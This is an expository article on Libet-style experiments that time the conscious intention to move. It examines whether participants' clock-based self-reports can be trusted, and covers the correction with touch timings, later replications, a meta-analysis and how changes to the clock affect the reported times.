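# Reports of When an Intention Became Conscious, and How Far Self-Reports Can Be Trusted

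## What a report of the moment of intention claims

In experiments on the timing of intention, people make a small movement whenever they like and then say when they first felt the intention to make it. The physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues in San Francisco published the best-known version in 1983, and other laboratories have repeated and varied it since. The answers are self-reports, or statements about one's own mental state. They are supposed to rest on introspection, a way of judging one's own current or very recent mental state that outside observers lack. Researchers compare the reported times with brain recordings, and some have drawn conclusions about free will from the difference. Those conclusions depend partly on whether people can date an intention to within a fraction of a second.

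One trial in the original study went roughly as follows. The participant lies back in a lounge chair facing a small round screen about two metres away. A tone sounds, and she relaxes, blinks if she wants to, and fixes her eyes on the centre of the screen. A spot of light starts at twelve o'clock and moves clockwise round the rim, past a scale like the seconds on a watch face, but it completes a circuit in 2.56 seconds instead of sixty. She lets it go round once, then flicks the fingers or wrist of her right hand, letting the urge to do so come "on its own at any time without any preplanning". The spot continues for another half second or more and stops. Then she says where it was when she first became aware of wanting to move.

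### The measures

The experimenters convert her answer into real time relative to the start of the movement and call the result W, the reported time of first awareness of the intention, urge or decision to move. A minus sign means before the movement. The spot takes 2,560 milliseconds to circle the clock, which is divided into sixty "seconds", so each "second" lasts about 43 milliseconds of real time. If she names a position five "seconds" earlier than where the spot was when her muscles became active, W is about −213 milliseconds.

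Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, collected two other times with the same clock. M is the time at which participants reported being aware that they "actually moved". S is the reported time of an outside stimulus, here a faint pulse to the back of the hand at unpredictable moments. The method is older than its use on intentions. According to *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, a 2019 review, Wilhelm Wundt pioneered it in the "complication experiment", in which people judged where a pendulum was when they experienced a stimulus.

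Electrodes on the scalp pick up the readiness potential, a slow negative drift in voltage that appears, on average, about a second before a self-paced movement. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023), in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?*, point out that the drift is very hard to make out in a single trial, so researchers typically average 40 or more trials to see it. Libet's finding that the drift begins several hundred milliseconds before W is the main reason people have worried about the accuracy of W.

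Accuracy depends on both bias, the average error of the reports, and precision, how little repeated reports scatter. Someone who dates every touch between 45 and 55 milliseconds too early is precise but biased, while someone whose answers fall up to 200 milliseconds on either side of the true time, and average out to it, is unbiased but imprecise. Experimenters can measure both for S, the reported time of a touch, because the stimulator logs the true time of the pulse.

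With W they cannot. Suppose that awareness really begins at time A relative to the movement, and that the report is off by an error e. Then, over many trials,

mean W = mean A + mean e

and only the left-hand side is observable. A mean W of −200 milliseconds is what one would get from awareness at −200 and no bias, from awareness at −150 and a bias of −50, or from awareness at −500 and a bias of +300. Running more trials pins down the left-hand side and does nothing to separate the two terms on the right. Libet and colleagues called their participants' reports reliable partly because the mean of W had a small standard error, which is fair enough as a point about precision. It leaves bias untouched. Their remedy was to take each participant's error in dating touches as an estimate of the error in dating intentions, and that works only so far as the two errors are alike.

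### An urge, a decision or an intention

It is also unclear which event participants are timing. Libet's team described it to them as "wanting" to move, and also as an "urge", an "intention" or a "decision", and most settled on "wanting" or "urge". The choice of word matters little in ordinary speech, but philosophers of action distinguish between these states, and the distinction matters for timing.

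An urge is a felt pull towards doing something, and a person can have one while fully intending not to give in to it. A person who intends to do something has settled on doing it. Triggiani and colleagues give the example of a man who wants to go to two parties on the same evening, one in San Diego and one in San Francisco. Wanting to go to both doesn't settle what he will do, and he starts making travel plans only once he intends to go to San Diego. Shepherd, in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, adopts the philosopher Alfred Mele's account of a decision as the momentary mental action of forming an intention, distinct from the deliberation that leads up to it and from the belief that one has decided. Intending to do something later also differs from intending to do it now. The woman in the chair has intended to flick her wrist at some point ever since she agreed to the task,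 and the clock is meant to time her intention to flick it now.

These could all happen at different times within one trial, and the wording of the instructions seems to make some difference. Triggiani and colleagues cite a 2021 meta-analysis of Libet-style studies in which the gap between W and M was 28 milliseconds longer when the instructions used the word "urge" than when they used "intention". The studies also differed in other ways, and 28 milliseconds is small compared with the gap between W and the readiness potential. Still, studies don't all define W the same way. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe the classic report as the moment participants decided to press the key, which on Mele's account is a different event from an urge.

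Triggiani and colleagues distinguish the onset of the brain state that constitutes an intention, the moment the participant becomes conscious of it, the time she reports, and the time at which she reports it. Their timeline omits the moment of becoming conscious because nobody knows where it belongs. Some researchers define intentions as conscious from the start, so for them the brain state and the awareness begin together. On Mele's account, as Shepherd explains it, someone who consciously decides is likewise aware of deciding from its onset, whereas an external event begins a little before anyone is aware of it. If that is right, a touch on the hand is a doubtful stand-in for a decision, because part of what happens between a touch and the awareness of it has no counterpart when a person decides.

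### When the onset is gradual

An experimenter who asks when someone was "first aware" of an intention is asking for an onset. The question makes sense for a light coming on, but less clearly for something that develops gradually, as an intention to move may well do.

One of Guggisberg and Mottaz's main objections to the clock, in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* (2013), is that a participant has to turn a continuous tendency to move into a yes-or-no answer, absent before the reported time and present after it. The time she gives therefore depends on where she puts the cutoff. In an invented example, awareness of the intention rises steadily from zero one second before the movement to full strength at the movement. A participant who counts herself aware at one fifth of full strength should answer −800 milliseconds, and one who waits for four fifths should answer −200, even though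 both had the same experience and read the clock correctly.

Guggisberg and Mottaz suspect that people date their final decision and leave out the period in which they were consciously considering whether to move. Libet's team had tried to prevent this by telling participants to report when wanting to move first appeared, and the participants said they could easily tell it from more general planning. But that instruction left unclear how faint an inclination should count.

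Guggisberg and Mottaz cite Fahle, Stemmler and Spang (2011), *How Much of the “Unconscious” is Just Pre*, as evidence of the effect. That study tested four people on binocular rivalry. Each eye saw a grating with a different orientation, and what the person saw shifted gradually back and forth between the two. When people tracked the change with a joystick, one transition took about 930 milliseconds on average. When they pressed a button instead, they did so near the middle of the transition, at about the point where the new grating had become dominant. About a quarter of the transitions reversed before halfway, which would give people a reason to wait. A single press can therefore hide most of a second of gradual change. Guggisberg and Mottaz describe the joystick as tracking decisions to move, but it tracked what people saw. Applying the result to intentions is an analogy, which Fahle and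 colleagues also make.

*Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) describes a typing task in which researchers interrupted people between words and asked whether they were about to type. The closer the interruption was to the expected start of the next word, the more likely people were to say yes. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and took the point where it crossed 50 per cent, about 1,081 milliseconds before the word, as the time of awareness. A different percentage would have given a different time from the same answers. The smooth curve also does not show that any one intention grew smoothly. If each intention began abruptly, but at a different distance from the next word, the pooled answers would look much the same.

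Some experiences do seem to arrive all at once. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, a vision experiment from 2007, people rated the visibility of a digit that was masked by another image shown shortly after it. At intermediate delays between the two, most ratings were at one end of the scale or the other. Rivalry and masking both concern vision, and they suggest opposite answers, so we can't infer from either whether an intention to move develops gradually or appears all at once.

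### From the experience to the answer

Suppose there is a reasonably sharp onset to report. Getting from it to a number still takes several steps.

1. *She notices the intention.* Guggisberg and Mottaz separate having an experience from the further act of taking note that one is having it. If the noticing lags, W comes out too late, that is, too close to the movement. An error in the other direction is possible as well: if she mistakes a vague sense that she will move soon for the urge itself, W comes out too early.

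2. *She sees the clock.* Vision takes time, and a position that reaches her late is already out of date, which makes the report too early. People also tend to see a moving object as further along its path than it is when something else flashes up beside it, and an error of that sort would make the report too late. Either should affect W, M and S together, and should change with the speed of the spot.

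3. *She matches the two.* People misjudge whether two events were simultaneous, and which way they err depends partly on what they were attending to, since the attended event tends to seem earlier. Some of Libet's participants said that they actively watched for the urge to move but did not watch for the movement in the same way. Attention could therefore bias W and M differently, and a correction based on touches might miss it.

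4. *She remembers the match.* The spot keeps moving after she has moved, so the position she has to recall is not the last one she saw. Forgetting adds scatter. A memory that slides towards the position at the movement adds bias. She may also have no usable memory of the match and work out when she must have decided from cues such as the time of the movement, which is retrospective inference. In that case, changing the cues should change W.

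5. *She puts it into words.* The dial had a number only at every fifth "second", with one unnumbered line halfway between. Someone who rounded to the nearest number could be off by up to 107 milliseconds, and her answers would bunch at the numbers. She may also take "urge" to mean something other than what the experimenter meant.

### Three ways for the report to go wrong

A report of −200 milliseconds can fail to give the time of an awareness in three ways. First, there may have been a definite moment of awareness that the participant misread because of an error in noticing, seeing or matching. W is then a flawed measurement of something real, and better clocks or a suitable correction should improve it.

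The intention may have become conscious at a definite moment that the participant misremembered, or never had access to and inferred. The answer is then at least partly a reconstruction, and events after the movement should be able to shift it. Libet and colleagues considered the possibility that the urge has an early conscious phase that leaves no memory, so that people can date only the later part. They replied that participants need to recall only the position of the spot, not the urge itself, but they granted that they could not rule the idea out and had no direct way to test it.

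Or there may have been no definite moment at this time scale. It may be true that the woman had no intention to move now when the spot started and had one just before her wrist moved. But there may be no fact about whether her awareness began at −300 or −200 milliseconds, much as there may be no fact about the second at which it got dark. One reason to think so is the gradual growth described above. Another is Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne's argument that the brain has no single moment of awareness. On either view, different ways of asking should keep giving different times, however carefully anyone asks.

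Guggisberg and Mottaz rank the possibilities by how much they would damage the method, from clock times that are merely imprecise to people having no introspective access to their intentions and confabulating, which means giving false accounts after the fact without knowing they have made them up. Triggiani and colleagues take the worst case seriously, suggesting that participants may flex a wrist without any clear experience of deciding to, and then report a time because the experimenter wants one. A person could also have a rough sense of when the urge came and estimate the exact time from when they moved.

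We cannot choose between these by comparing the report with the true time of awareness, because no instrument measures it. Electrodes over the muscle record when the movement happens, and the stimulator records when the touch happens. Libet's team could therefore tell participants in training how far off their reports of the touches were, but told them that no answer could be inaccurate for W and M. A better brain recording would not solve the problem on its own. It could time a change in the brain to the millisecond, but researchers would still have to show that this change, and not one before or after it, accompanies becoming aware, and the evidence for that would eventually include what people report. Libet and colleagues accepted this point and treated the report as the primary evidence.

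Experimenters can check W only indirectly. They can have people date events whose time is known, change what happens after the movement to see whether W shifts, or ask about the intention in another way. Each check relies on its own assumption. In the probe method, for example, experimenters interrupt people at random moments and ask whether they were already preparing to move. This usually puts the onset of intention one to two seconds before the movement, far earlier than the clock method does. But *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, notes that the probe method assumes people can judge instantly whether they are preparing to move. If that judgement takes, say, 300 milliseconds, the method will place the intention 300 milliseconds too early.

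## Libet's 1983 experiment with a rotating clock

In the original study, Libet and colleagues tested six right-handed college students, but the results come from only five because one student's brain recordings were too poor to use. Each student had one or two half-days of training and then six to eight half-day sessions, usually a week apart. The five students made about 1,500 movements in total while timing their intentions, so each person's average rests on a lot of data despite the small sample.

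### The sessions

Trials came in series of 40, and students reported only one kind of event in each series. The first four regular sessions followed the same plan, beginning with 25 practice touches. After every five, the experimenters told the student where the spot had really been. A W series and an M series followed, each after ten practice trials, and their order alternated from one session to the next. Each session ended with a series of 40 touches. These came at random times during the second or third turn of the clock, roughly when a movement might have come, so that the student had to watch and wait in much the same way. Later sessions consisted mostly of W series.

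Electrodes on the right forearm picked up the start of muscle activity, which counts as time zero for W and M. The computer had to average the scalp recordings over the 40 trials, so each W series produced only one usable readiness potential. The study's main comparison is between that averaged curve and the mean of the reports from the same series.

After each W series, the experimenters also asked whether any movement had come as a surprise, with no urge before it. Three of the five students said this had happened in one of their series, usually for a few movements. Libet's team took these answers as a sign that students weren't inventing urges to satisfy the instructions. This gives some reassurance that the students had urges to report, but it doesn't help establish when those urges began.

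### Two ways of reporting

In half of the early sessions, students used the absolute mode, naming the spot's position on the dial. In the other half, they used the order mode. After the movement, the spot ran on for a while, then jumped to a new position and stopped. The student said whether her awareness had come before, at, or after that position. Most students found the order mode a little easier.

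A time can be recovered from the order answers because the computer chose the stopping positions. In one series they ran from 400 milliseconds before the movement to 200 after it, in steps of 15. If a student noted the spot at −145, she should answer "awareness first" for every stop later than −145 and "spot first" for every earlier one. Counting the "awareness first" answers therefore gives the distance from the top of the range down to the position she noted:

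mean W = top of range − 15 × (points − ½)

Each "awareness first" answer counts as one point and each "together" answer as half a point. The student gave 19 "awareness first" answers and 8 "together" answers, and Libet's team counted one missing answer as half a point, for a total of 23½. Mean W is then 200 − 15 × 23, or −145 milliseconds. The method gives an average for the series but no times for single trials.

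### The reported times

W averaged −204 milliseconds over 37 series, M averaged −86 over 20 and S averaged −47 over 22. The mean W was before the movement in every series, but not every individual W was. In one series, a student placed the wish to move 43 milliseconds after the muscle became active in two reports, and at the same moment in four.

The students also differed a good deal from one another. Each did all three kinds of series in four sessions. The following times, in milliseconds, are averages of the published session means.

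| Student | W | M | S | W minus S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.B. | −119 | −59 | −40 | −79 |
| G.L. | −316 | −202 | −167 | −149 |
| B.D. | −166 | +51 | +83 | −249 |
| S.S. | −257 | −117 | −111 | −145 |
| C.M. | −222 | −103 | −20 | −202 |
| Mean | −216 | −86 | −51 | −165 |

On average, the time at which students reported moving (M) came before their muscles became active. A gap of about 40 milliseconds remains after subtracting S, their average error in timing a skin stimulus. Libet's team suggested that people become aware of the outgoing command to move rather than the movement itself. Times reported using the clock may also have been too early.

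The onset of the readiness potential depended on whether students had planned ahead. Libet's team sorted the series by the form of the potential, which corresponded to what the students recalled. The team judged the onset by eye, and a second investigator checked it. They also calculated the point after which 90 per cent of the area under the curve lay.

| Series | Number | Onset by eye (ms) | Onset by area (ms) | Mean W (ms) |
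|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some planning recalled | 12 | −1,025 | −784 | −233 |
| All movements spontaneous, earlier onset | 20 | −535 | −527 | −192 |
| All movements spontaneous, later onset | 5 | −270 | −517 | −183 |

Even in the first group, students remembered planning only a minority of the movements. In the second group, which matters most to Libet's argument, the potential began about 340 milliseconds before W. In the last row, the two methods of finding the onset give results that differ by almost 250 milliseconds. In a replication, *Lost in time* (2015), one method put the intention before the readiness potential for one participant, reversing Libet's order.

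### Correcting W with the touches

The students reported the touches 47 milliseconds too early on average, so perhaps they reported their intentions 47 milliseconds too early as well. Libet's correction is a subtraction:

−204 − (−47) = −157

Libet rounded this to −150. The correction moves W closer to the movement, which widens the gap between the readiness potential and the reported intention.

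To see what the correction assumes, let A again be the true time of awareness and let e(W) be the error in reporting it. A touch also takes some time to be felt. Call that delay D, and call the error in reporting the felt touch e(S). Then, on average,

W − S = A + e(W) − D − e(S)

The corrected figure equals A only if e(W) = D + e(S). That is, the error in dating an intention must equal the total shift in dating a touch, including the time the touch takes to become conscious.

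Libet's own theory of sensation makes that hard to assume. *Decoding time from space*, a review of research with such clocks, explains that he thought people become conscious of a touch about half a second after the brain detects it, but that the experience is "referred back" to the time of the touch. If so, D is about 500 milliseconds and e(S) nearly cancels it, so an S close to zero would be the sum of two large shifts in opposite directions. An intention has no outside stimulus to be referred back to, so it is unclear why its error should be the same.

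The students' own figures give a further reason for doubt. B.D. dated touches 123 milliseconds later than S.B. did, and movements 110 milliseconds later, as one would expect if B.D. read the clock later. But B.D. dated intentions 47 milliseconds earlier. Either B.D.'s intentions became conscious much sooner, or a habit that affects how someone dates touches and movements doesn't affect how they date intentions in the same way. Subtracting S assumes the first explanation. It also moves B.D. from the second-latest W to the earliest.

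S was not always stable within one person either. S.B.'s average error on touches was between −12 and −53 milliseconds in the first four sessions and +157 in the sixth. One W series from the sixth session had a mean of −118. Correcting it with the same day's touches gives −275, while correcting it with the average from the first four sessions gives −78. Averaging over sessions and people hides this variation, and the figure of −150 is partly the result of errors in different directions cancelling out.

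### Libet's case for the reports

Libet and his colleagues relied first on the consistency of the reports. The standard error of the mean W in a series, which measures how much that mean would vary if the series were repeated, ranged from 10 to 46 milliseconds. Each series had 40 trials, so the scatter of single reports is the standard error multiplied by the square root of 40. A standard error of 20 milliseconds thus corresponds to a scatter of about 126 milliseconds, which is large for a single trial but small enough for the average to be useful. The gap between the readiness potential and W was usually many times the standard error, so chance variation in the reports is a poor explanation of the gap, though a constant bias would not show up in the standard error.

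They also pointed out that the two ways of reporting agreed. Averaging the published series means gives about −200 milliseconds for naming a position and −215 for judging order. For individual students, the two differed by up to about 80 milliseconds, but in no consistent direction. This agreement is evidence against some errors, such as rounding to the nearest number on the dial. Someone who rounded would do so when naming a position but not when judging order, so rounding can't have had much effect on the average.

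But both modes start from the same act, in which the student notes where the spot is when she becomes aware of wanting to move. They differ only in how she passes that position on. Suppose that she becomes aware at −500 milliseconds but, for whatever reason, notes the position at −200. In the absolute mode she names −200. In the order mode she says "awareness first" for stops after −200 and "spot first" for stops before it, which also gives −200. If *e* is the error she makes in noting and remembering the position, and *a* and *o* are the errors added by each way of reporting it, then

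mean W (absolute) = A + e + a

mean W (order) = A + e + o

The difference between them is *a* − *o*. The shared error *e* cancels out, so the two modes would agree equally well whether *e* were zero or 300 milliseconds. Similarly, two thermometers with the same manufacturing fault can agree with each other while both are wrong.

The touches were meant to account for the shared error, and they are the best part of the defence because the experimenters knew when each touch had happened. They show that the students could use the clock and that their average error with it was small compared with 340 milliseconds. But the students had practised on touches with feedback, which they could not get for W. Practice might have improved their use of the clock in general, or it might have taught them only how to date touches. If it taught them only that, S would make the method look more accurate for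 intentions than it is.

A further argument was that students gave different times for wanting and for moving. W came before M by more than 100 milliseconds on average, and in 19 of the 20 sessions in which a student reported both. People who had no idea when they wanted to move might have given the time of the movement for both. *(Non)-experiencing the intention to move*, a later paper, lends this some support by reporting that even participants without prior practice at timing their movements separated the two. But someone who believes that wanting comes before moving could produce the same difference by naming a clock position slightly earlier than that of the movement. Libet's team considered whether awareness of the movement might distort W, and answered that students said they had concentrated on their earliest awareness of the urge, but this answer also relies on introspection. The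 team added that W came out about 50 milliseconds earlier, not later, in sessions that began with an M series. Later researchers have used this effect to argue against the method.

Libet's team also considered the possibility that people can date only the end of an urge. They cited experiments by Robert Efron in which people easily told the onset of a sensation from its end. Changing the length of a stimulus also did not change when its onset seemed to occur. These results make it less likely that people are generally bad at dating onsets. However, an experimenter had switched on the stimuli, and an urge may not have such a clear start.

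### Replications

Few researchers have repeated the whole experiment. Dominik, Dostál and colleagues (2018) describe one attempt in *EEG data and introspective reports from the Libet's experiment replication*. Eight participants each attended seven sessions, the first for training, and clicked a mouse instead of flexing the wrist. They did W, M and S series in both reporting modes, with the same clock speed and series of about 40 trials. As in Libet's experiment, the readiness potential started before W, but the reported times were later. According to Triggiani and colleagues, W was on average 105 milliseconds later than in the original, M was 117 later and S was 193 later. Added to Libet's averages, these differences give times of about −100, +30 and +145 milliseconds.

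The investigators suspected that the differences arose because they had not trained participants on touches. If so, a little practice with feedback can shift reports of touches by a fifth of a second and reports of intentions by about half as much. Subtracting S from W does not make the two laboratories' results agree either. It gives about −157 milliseconds for Libet and −245 milliseconds for the replication, so the replication's W is 105 milliseconds later than Libet's before the correction and 88 milliseconds earlier after it.

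Average W times also vary widely across partial replications. Triggiani and colleagues list averages of −74, −150 and −228 milliseconds, and one of about −355 from a study with eight participants. Some of the variation arises because studies define the movement differently. A button press registers later than the first muscle activity, so W looks earlier in studies that measure it from the press.

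Braun, Wessler and Friese (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments*, allowed for this by shifting the reports from such studies by 60 milliseconds. They pooled 43 studies with 804 participants, and half of the studies had 14 or fewer. A different shift would change the pooled W and M but not the interval between them.

| Interval | Average (ms) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval | Studies |
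|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset of brain activity to W | −479 | −614 to −344 | −842 to −116 | 6 |
| Onset of brain activity to movement | −698 | −987 to −409 | −1,474 to +79 | 6 |
| W to movement | −122 | −156 to −89 | −257 to +12 | 33 |
| M to movement | +13 | +1 to +24 | −31 to +56 | 33 |
| W to M | −134 | −156 to −111 | −214 to −53 | 23 |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval is wider because it estimates where the true result of another similar study would probably fall. For W, the prediction interval runs from a quarter of a second before the movement to just after it.

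The pooled results show brain activity, intention and movement in the same order Libet found, but M now falls slightly after the movement. This suggests that his early M was peculiar to his five participants or their training. The interval that matters most for his argument, from the onset of brain activity to W, was measured in only six of the studies, with 53 participants in total. Braun and colleagues found six more studies that had recorded both brain activity and reports, but the onset times were unpublished and the researchers did not supply them when asked. One test for missing studies reduced the estimated interval from 479 to 422 milliseconds, which is still a large gap.

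The way people answered may matter more than Libet's comparison of two modes suggested. W averaged −131 milliseconds in studies where people entered the time with a mouse or keyboard, and −56 milliseconds in studies where they said it aloud. Only six studies used spoken answers, and they may have differed from the others in other ways. Pooling the studies also can't remove an error that they share.

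### What the conclusion requires

Libet and his colleagues concluded from these times that the brain can begin a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously, and usually does. *Volition and the Brain*, a later look back at the study, explains the reasoning: causes must come before their effects, so an intention that appears 200 milliseconds before a movement can't have set off brain activity that was already under way. Libet's team thought that consciousness could still have some control over action, because a person could veto the movement in the 150 to 200 milliseconds between W and the muscle activity. They also said that their results did not rule out conscious initiation of acts that follow deliberation.

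W, the reported time of awareness, can be somewhat wrong without changing the order of events. In the 20 spontaneous series where the readiness potential began earlier, awareness would have to begin about 340 milliseconds before the reported time to coincide with it. In the five where it began later, the error would have to be 87 milliseconds if one judges the onset by eye, or 334 if one uses the area. An error in the opposite direction would strengthen the claim about unconscious initiation but weaken the claim about the veto, because people who became aware 150 milliseconds later than they reported would have almost no time left to stop. Both claims also depend on what the readiness potential measures, which later researchers have disputed.

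## How well people read a clock when the true time is known

The practice of dating an event by a moving object comes from astronomy. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, astronomers timed a star's passage across a line in the telescope by the "eye and ear" method. They listened to a ticking clock, noted where the star was before and after it crossed, and estimated the moment in between. In 1796, David Kinnebrook, an assistant at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, lost his job because his times disagreed with those of the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, who assumed that Kinnebrook was in error. Neither man had an independent record of when the stars crossed, so the disagreement showed only that at least one of them was wrong. The Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel later showed that observers differ by a steady amount, however well trained, and called this the "personal equation".

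In Wundt's complication experiments, people watched a moving pointer and said where it was when they heard a sound. The experimenter knew where it had really been, and could measure each error directly. A negative error means the reported time was too early, and a positive one means it was too late. According to *Decoding time from space*, Wundt took the word "complication" from the philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart and used it for the way sensations combine with attention and other processes to form a single percept. Wundt thought this combining itself shifted the perceived time, so people who gave the wrong position had not simply been careless.

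Wundt and his successors found that people tended to answer too early with a slow pointer and too late with a fast one, and later still when several stimuli came at once. Geiger found that people were more likely to answer too late if the sound came while the pointer was moving down the right side of the dial, and too early if it came while the pointer was moving up the left. He also found that long practice made people's answers later without making them more precise.

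### Why people misplace a moving pointer

The error in dating an outside event, like Libet's S, combines the delay before awareness with a bias that can go either way. The experimenter can measure the total but not how much each contributes. The delay varies with the event. In one experiment, people heard tones of 62 to 78 decibels over 60-decibel background noise, and dated the louder ones earlier. Their reaction times fell more steeply than their reported times, so louder sounds seem to speed up reactions mostly by making people respond faster once they hear them, rather than hear them sooner. The delay also differs between the senses. For a flash and a sound to seem simultaneous, the flash has to come about 60 to 80 milliseconds first. If a pointer behaved like a flash, people would match a sound to a position the pointer had already left, and answer too early.

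But a clock's pointer moves continuously, and errors in judging moving objects push reports the opposite way. People see a moving object as further along than it is when something flashes beside it (the flash-lag effect), and they remember it as further along its path than it was (representational momentum). Both errors should make reports too late, and the balance between early and late errors may differ for other kinds of events.

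Attention may matter as much as any of these. Haggard and Cole had people press a key that set off a sound. When participants learned only after pressing which of the two events to report, they gave almost the same time for both, somewhere between the press and the sound. When they knew beforehand, their reports were much less biased. In the experiments described in *Decoding time from space*, the spread of attention around the dial predicted the reported times, even with eye movements controlled, and shifting people's attention shifted their reports. People can't know when a touch will come, but they have some idea of when they are about to flick their wrist. If this makes them attend to the dial differently in the two cases, their reading errors will differ too.

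### Touches, flashes and clicks

Libet had corrected W using the errors people made in timing touches. In 2008, Danquah, Farrell and O'Boyle repeated that part of his experiment and added sight and hearing. Their participants timed a mild electric shock, a flash in the centre of the clock and a click through headphones. *Exposing some holes in Libet's classic free will study* (Jarrett, 2008) reports that people timed the shocks too early, and the flashes and clicks too early by an even larger margin.

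The participants read the same clock in each case, so an error in reading it that was unrelated to the event would have shifted all three reports by the same amount. At least some of the error must therefore come from the events themselves, or from how people divided their attention between the event and the clock. This is a problem for the correction, because it isn't obvious whether an intention is more like a shock, a flash or a click.

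The choice makes a large difference. Danquah and colleagues' average error for sounds was −166 milliseconds. Wolpe and colleagues, in a later study, found an average of +95. Either figure can take the place of Libet's −47 in his own subtraction:

| Events used for the correction | Average error (ms) | Libet's W after correction (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Touches, Libet | −47 | −157 |
| Sounds, Danquah and colleagues | −166 | −38 |
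| Sounds, Wolpe and colleagues | +95 | −299 |

The corrected W shifts by 261 milliseconds depending on which set of sounds is used, from almost the start of the movement to well before it, even though the reports of intention are the same. The readiness potential still comes before W in both cases. The gap between them, about 340 milliseconds in Libet's main series, would grow to about 510 with the first set of sounds and shrink to about 250 with the second. Danquah and colleagues thought that Libet had underestimated the gap. But the first set, which widens it, would leave people only 38 milliseconds to veto the movement, and the veto Libet proposed needed 150 to 200.

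Average errors in reading the clock can differ between groups even when the laboratory and the sound are the same. Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding*, ran the same procedure on two groups, of 39 and 40 people. On the standard clock, the first group dated a tone 16 milliseconds too late on average, and the second dated it 38 milliseconds too early. That difference is about three and a half times its standard error, which chance would not easily explain. The first group was older on average (26 against 20), but nobody has shown that age was the reason. Libet's W becomes −220 milliseconds when corrected for the first group's average error and −166 when corrected for the second's.

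### Changing the clock

In a second experiment, Danquah and colleagues varied the speed of the spot, which took 1,280, 2,560 or 5,120 milliseconds to complete a circuit. The faster the spot moved, the later people dated the touches, and the closer they came to the true time.

This result could arise if people misplace the spot by a fixed distance. Someone who always names a position two divisions behind the true one will be 85 milliseconds early on the standard clock, 171 on the slow one and 43 on the fast one. A fixed delay in becoming aware of the touch would instead give the same error in milliseconds at every speed. Danquah and colleagues' result suggests that at least part of the error in S comes from misjudging where the spot is.

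The same pattern does not turn up everywhere. Ivanof and colleagues used the same three speeds in their 2021 experiments, and in some blocks people dated a tone or a press of a key that occurred on its own:

| Time per circuit (ms) | Tone, first group | Tone, second group | Keypress, first group | Keypress, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | +28 | −31 | −23 | −28 |
| 2,560 | +16 | −38 | −8 | −39 |
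| 5,120 | +27 | −34 | +12 | −10 |

Errors on tones, in milliseconds, hardly changed with clock speed. On the slow clock, people reported keypresses latest relative to their true times, the reverse of what Danquah and colleagues found for touches. The study was about how actions and their effects seem to draw together in time, and its statistical tests did not cover these raw errors, so the smaller differences may be noise. But the results give no sign of a single speed effect that could be measured with touches and applied to everything else.

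W also changes with the clock's speed. Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulations of Libet clock parameters affect intention timing awareness*, asked 25 women to press a key whenever they liked and report when they first felt the urge. Each block had 27 trials after three practice trials. The team had planned for 40 participants, but the pandemic cut the study short. W was closer to the keypress on the fast clock than on the standard or slow one. The difference between the standard and slow clocks was not significant in the published paper, but it was in Ivanof's (2020) doctoral thesis, *On the influence of Libet clock parameters on intentional binding*, which reports the same data with a different statistical test.

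Scoring might account for a little of this. A dial position doesn't show how many circuits ago the hand was there, so researchers assume that the reported time lies within half a circuit of the event, which is 640 milliseconds on the fast clock. Someone who felt an urge 800 milliseconds before pressing would count as having felt it 480 milliseconds afterwards, and a few such answers would pull the average towards the keypress. Ivanof and colleagues removed extreme answers, which should have limited the problem.

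W also differed between a dial marked only at 30-minute steps and one with no marks, and between the 30-minute dial and one marked every five minutes. The paper describes the times from the sparsely marked dial as earlier, but the discussion in Ivanof's thesis gives the opposite direction, so the evidence that markings affect W is stronger than the evidence for which way they shift it. Hand length made no clear difference. Dial size very probably made none, since the data were between seven and eight times as likely if size had no effect as if it had one.

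People who gave early W times in one block generally gave early times in the others, but their times on the fast clock correlated only weakly with the rest. W was therefore least consistent at the speed where people dated touches with the least bias, so choosing a clock by how well people date touches with it may not give the best clock for intentions.

M seems to be more robust. Pockett and Miller changed seven things at once, including the speed and size of the spot, the radius of the dial and where people looked. Only the instruction to report either the start or the end of the movement affected the reported time of the keypress. They concluded that the method was sound, which may be true for movements. A participant can feel the beginning and end of a keypress, so telling her which to report removes an ambiguity, but nobody can give an equally clear instruction about an urge.

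Replacing the dial had the largest effect. Ivanof's thesis cites an experiment by Banks and Isham in which the gap between W and M was 30 milliseconds with a digital clock, 138 with an ordinary dial and 380 with a display of numbers that changed at random. That range of 350 milliseconds is as large as the interval between the readiness potential and W in Libet's main series. People may have made large errors with the random display simply because it was hard to use. However, it does prevent them from working backwards from the movement and naming a slightly earlier position, so they have to remember a number or guess.

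### Dating a decision

Experimenters can narrow down the time of a decision in a speeded task more than the time of a self-paced intention. If someone has to press a key as soon as she hears a tone, her decision must come after the tone and before the press, and the experimenter can measure that interval on every trial.

In four experiments, Miller and colleagues had participants respond to tones and then use a rectangular clock to report when the tone had sounded, when they had decided or when they had pressed the key (*Subjective reports of stimulus, response, and decision times in speeded tasks*, 2010). The researchers checked whether the reported decision times were possible given the actual reaction times, and whether changes to the task affected both in the same way.

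Participants timed the tones accurately on average. Individual participants' average errors ranged from 40 milliseconds too early to 33 too late, but each person's answers varied around their own average with a standard deviation of about 111 milliseconds. The reported decision times were worse. Many were implausibly early or late, and 10 to 15 per cent fell after the keypress that the decision was supposed to cause.

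*Decoding time from space* treats this as clear evidence that people can't date such events accurately. That seems right for single trials, but it is less clear that the averages are biased, because scatter alone could produce the impossible reports of deciding after the press. Suppose that reports of decisions are unbiased, follow a bell curve and scatter as much as reports of tones. If people really decide 115 milliseconds before pressing, about 15 per cent of their reports will fall after the press, and if they decide 142 milliseconds before, about 10 per cent will. Both are believable times for a decision in a fast task. People who read the clock imprecisely but without bias would therefore be expected to give some late answers, though biased readers could give them too.

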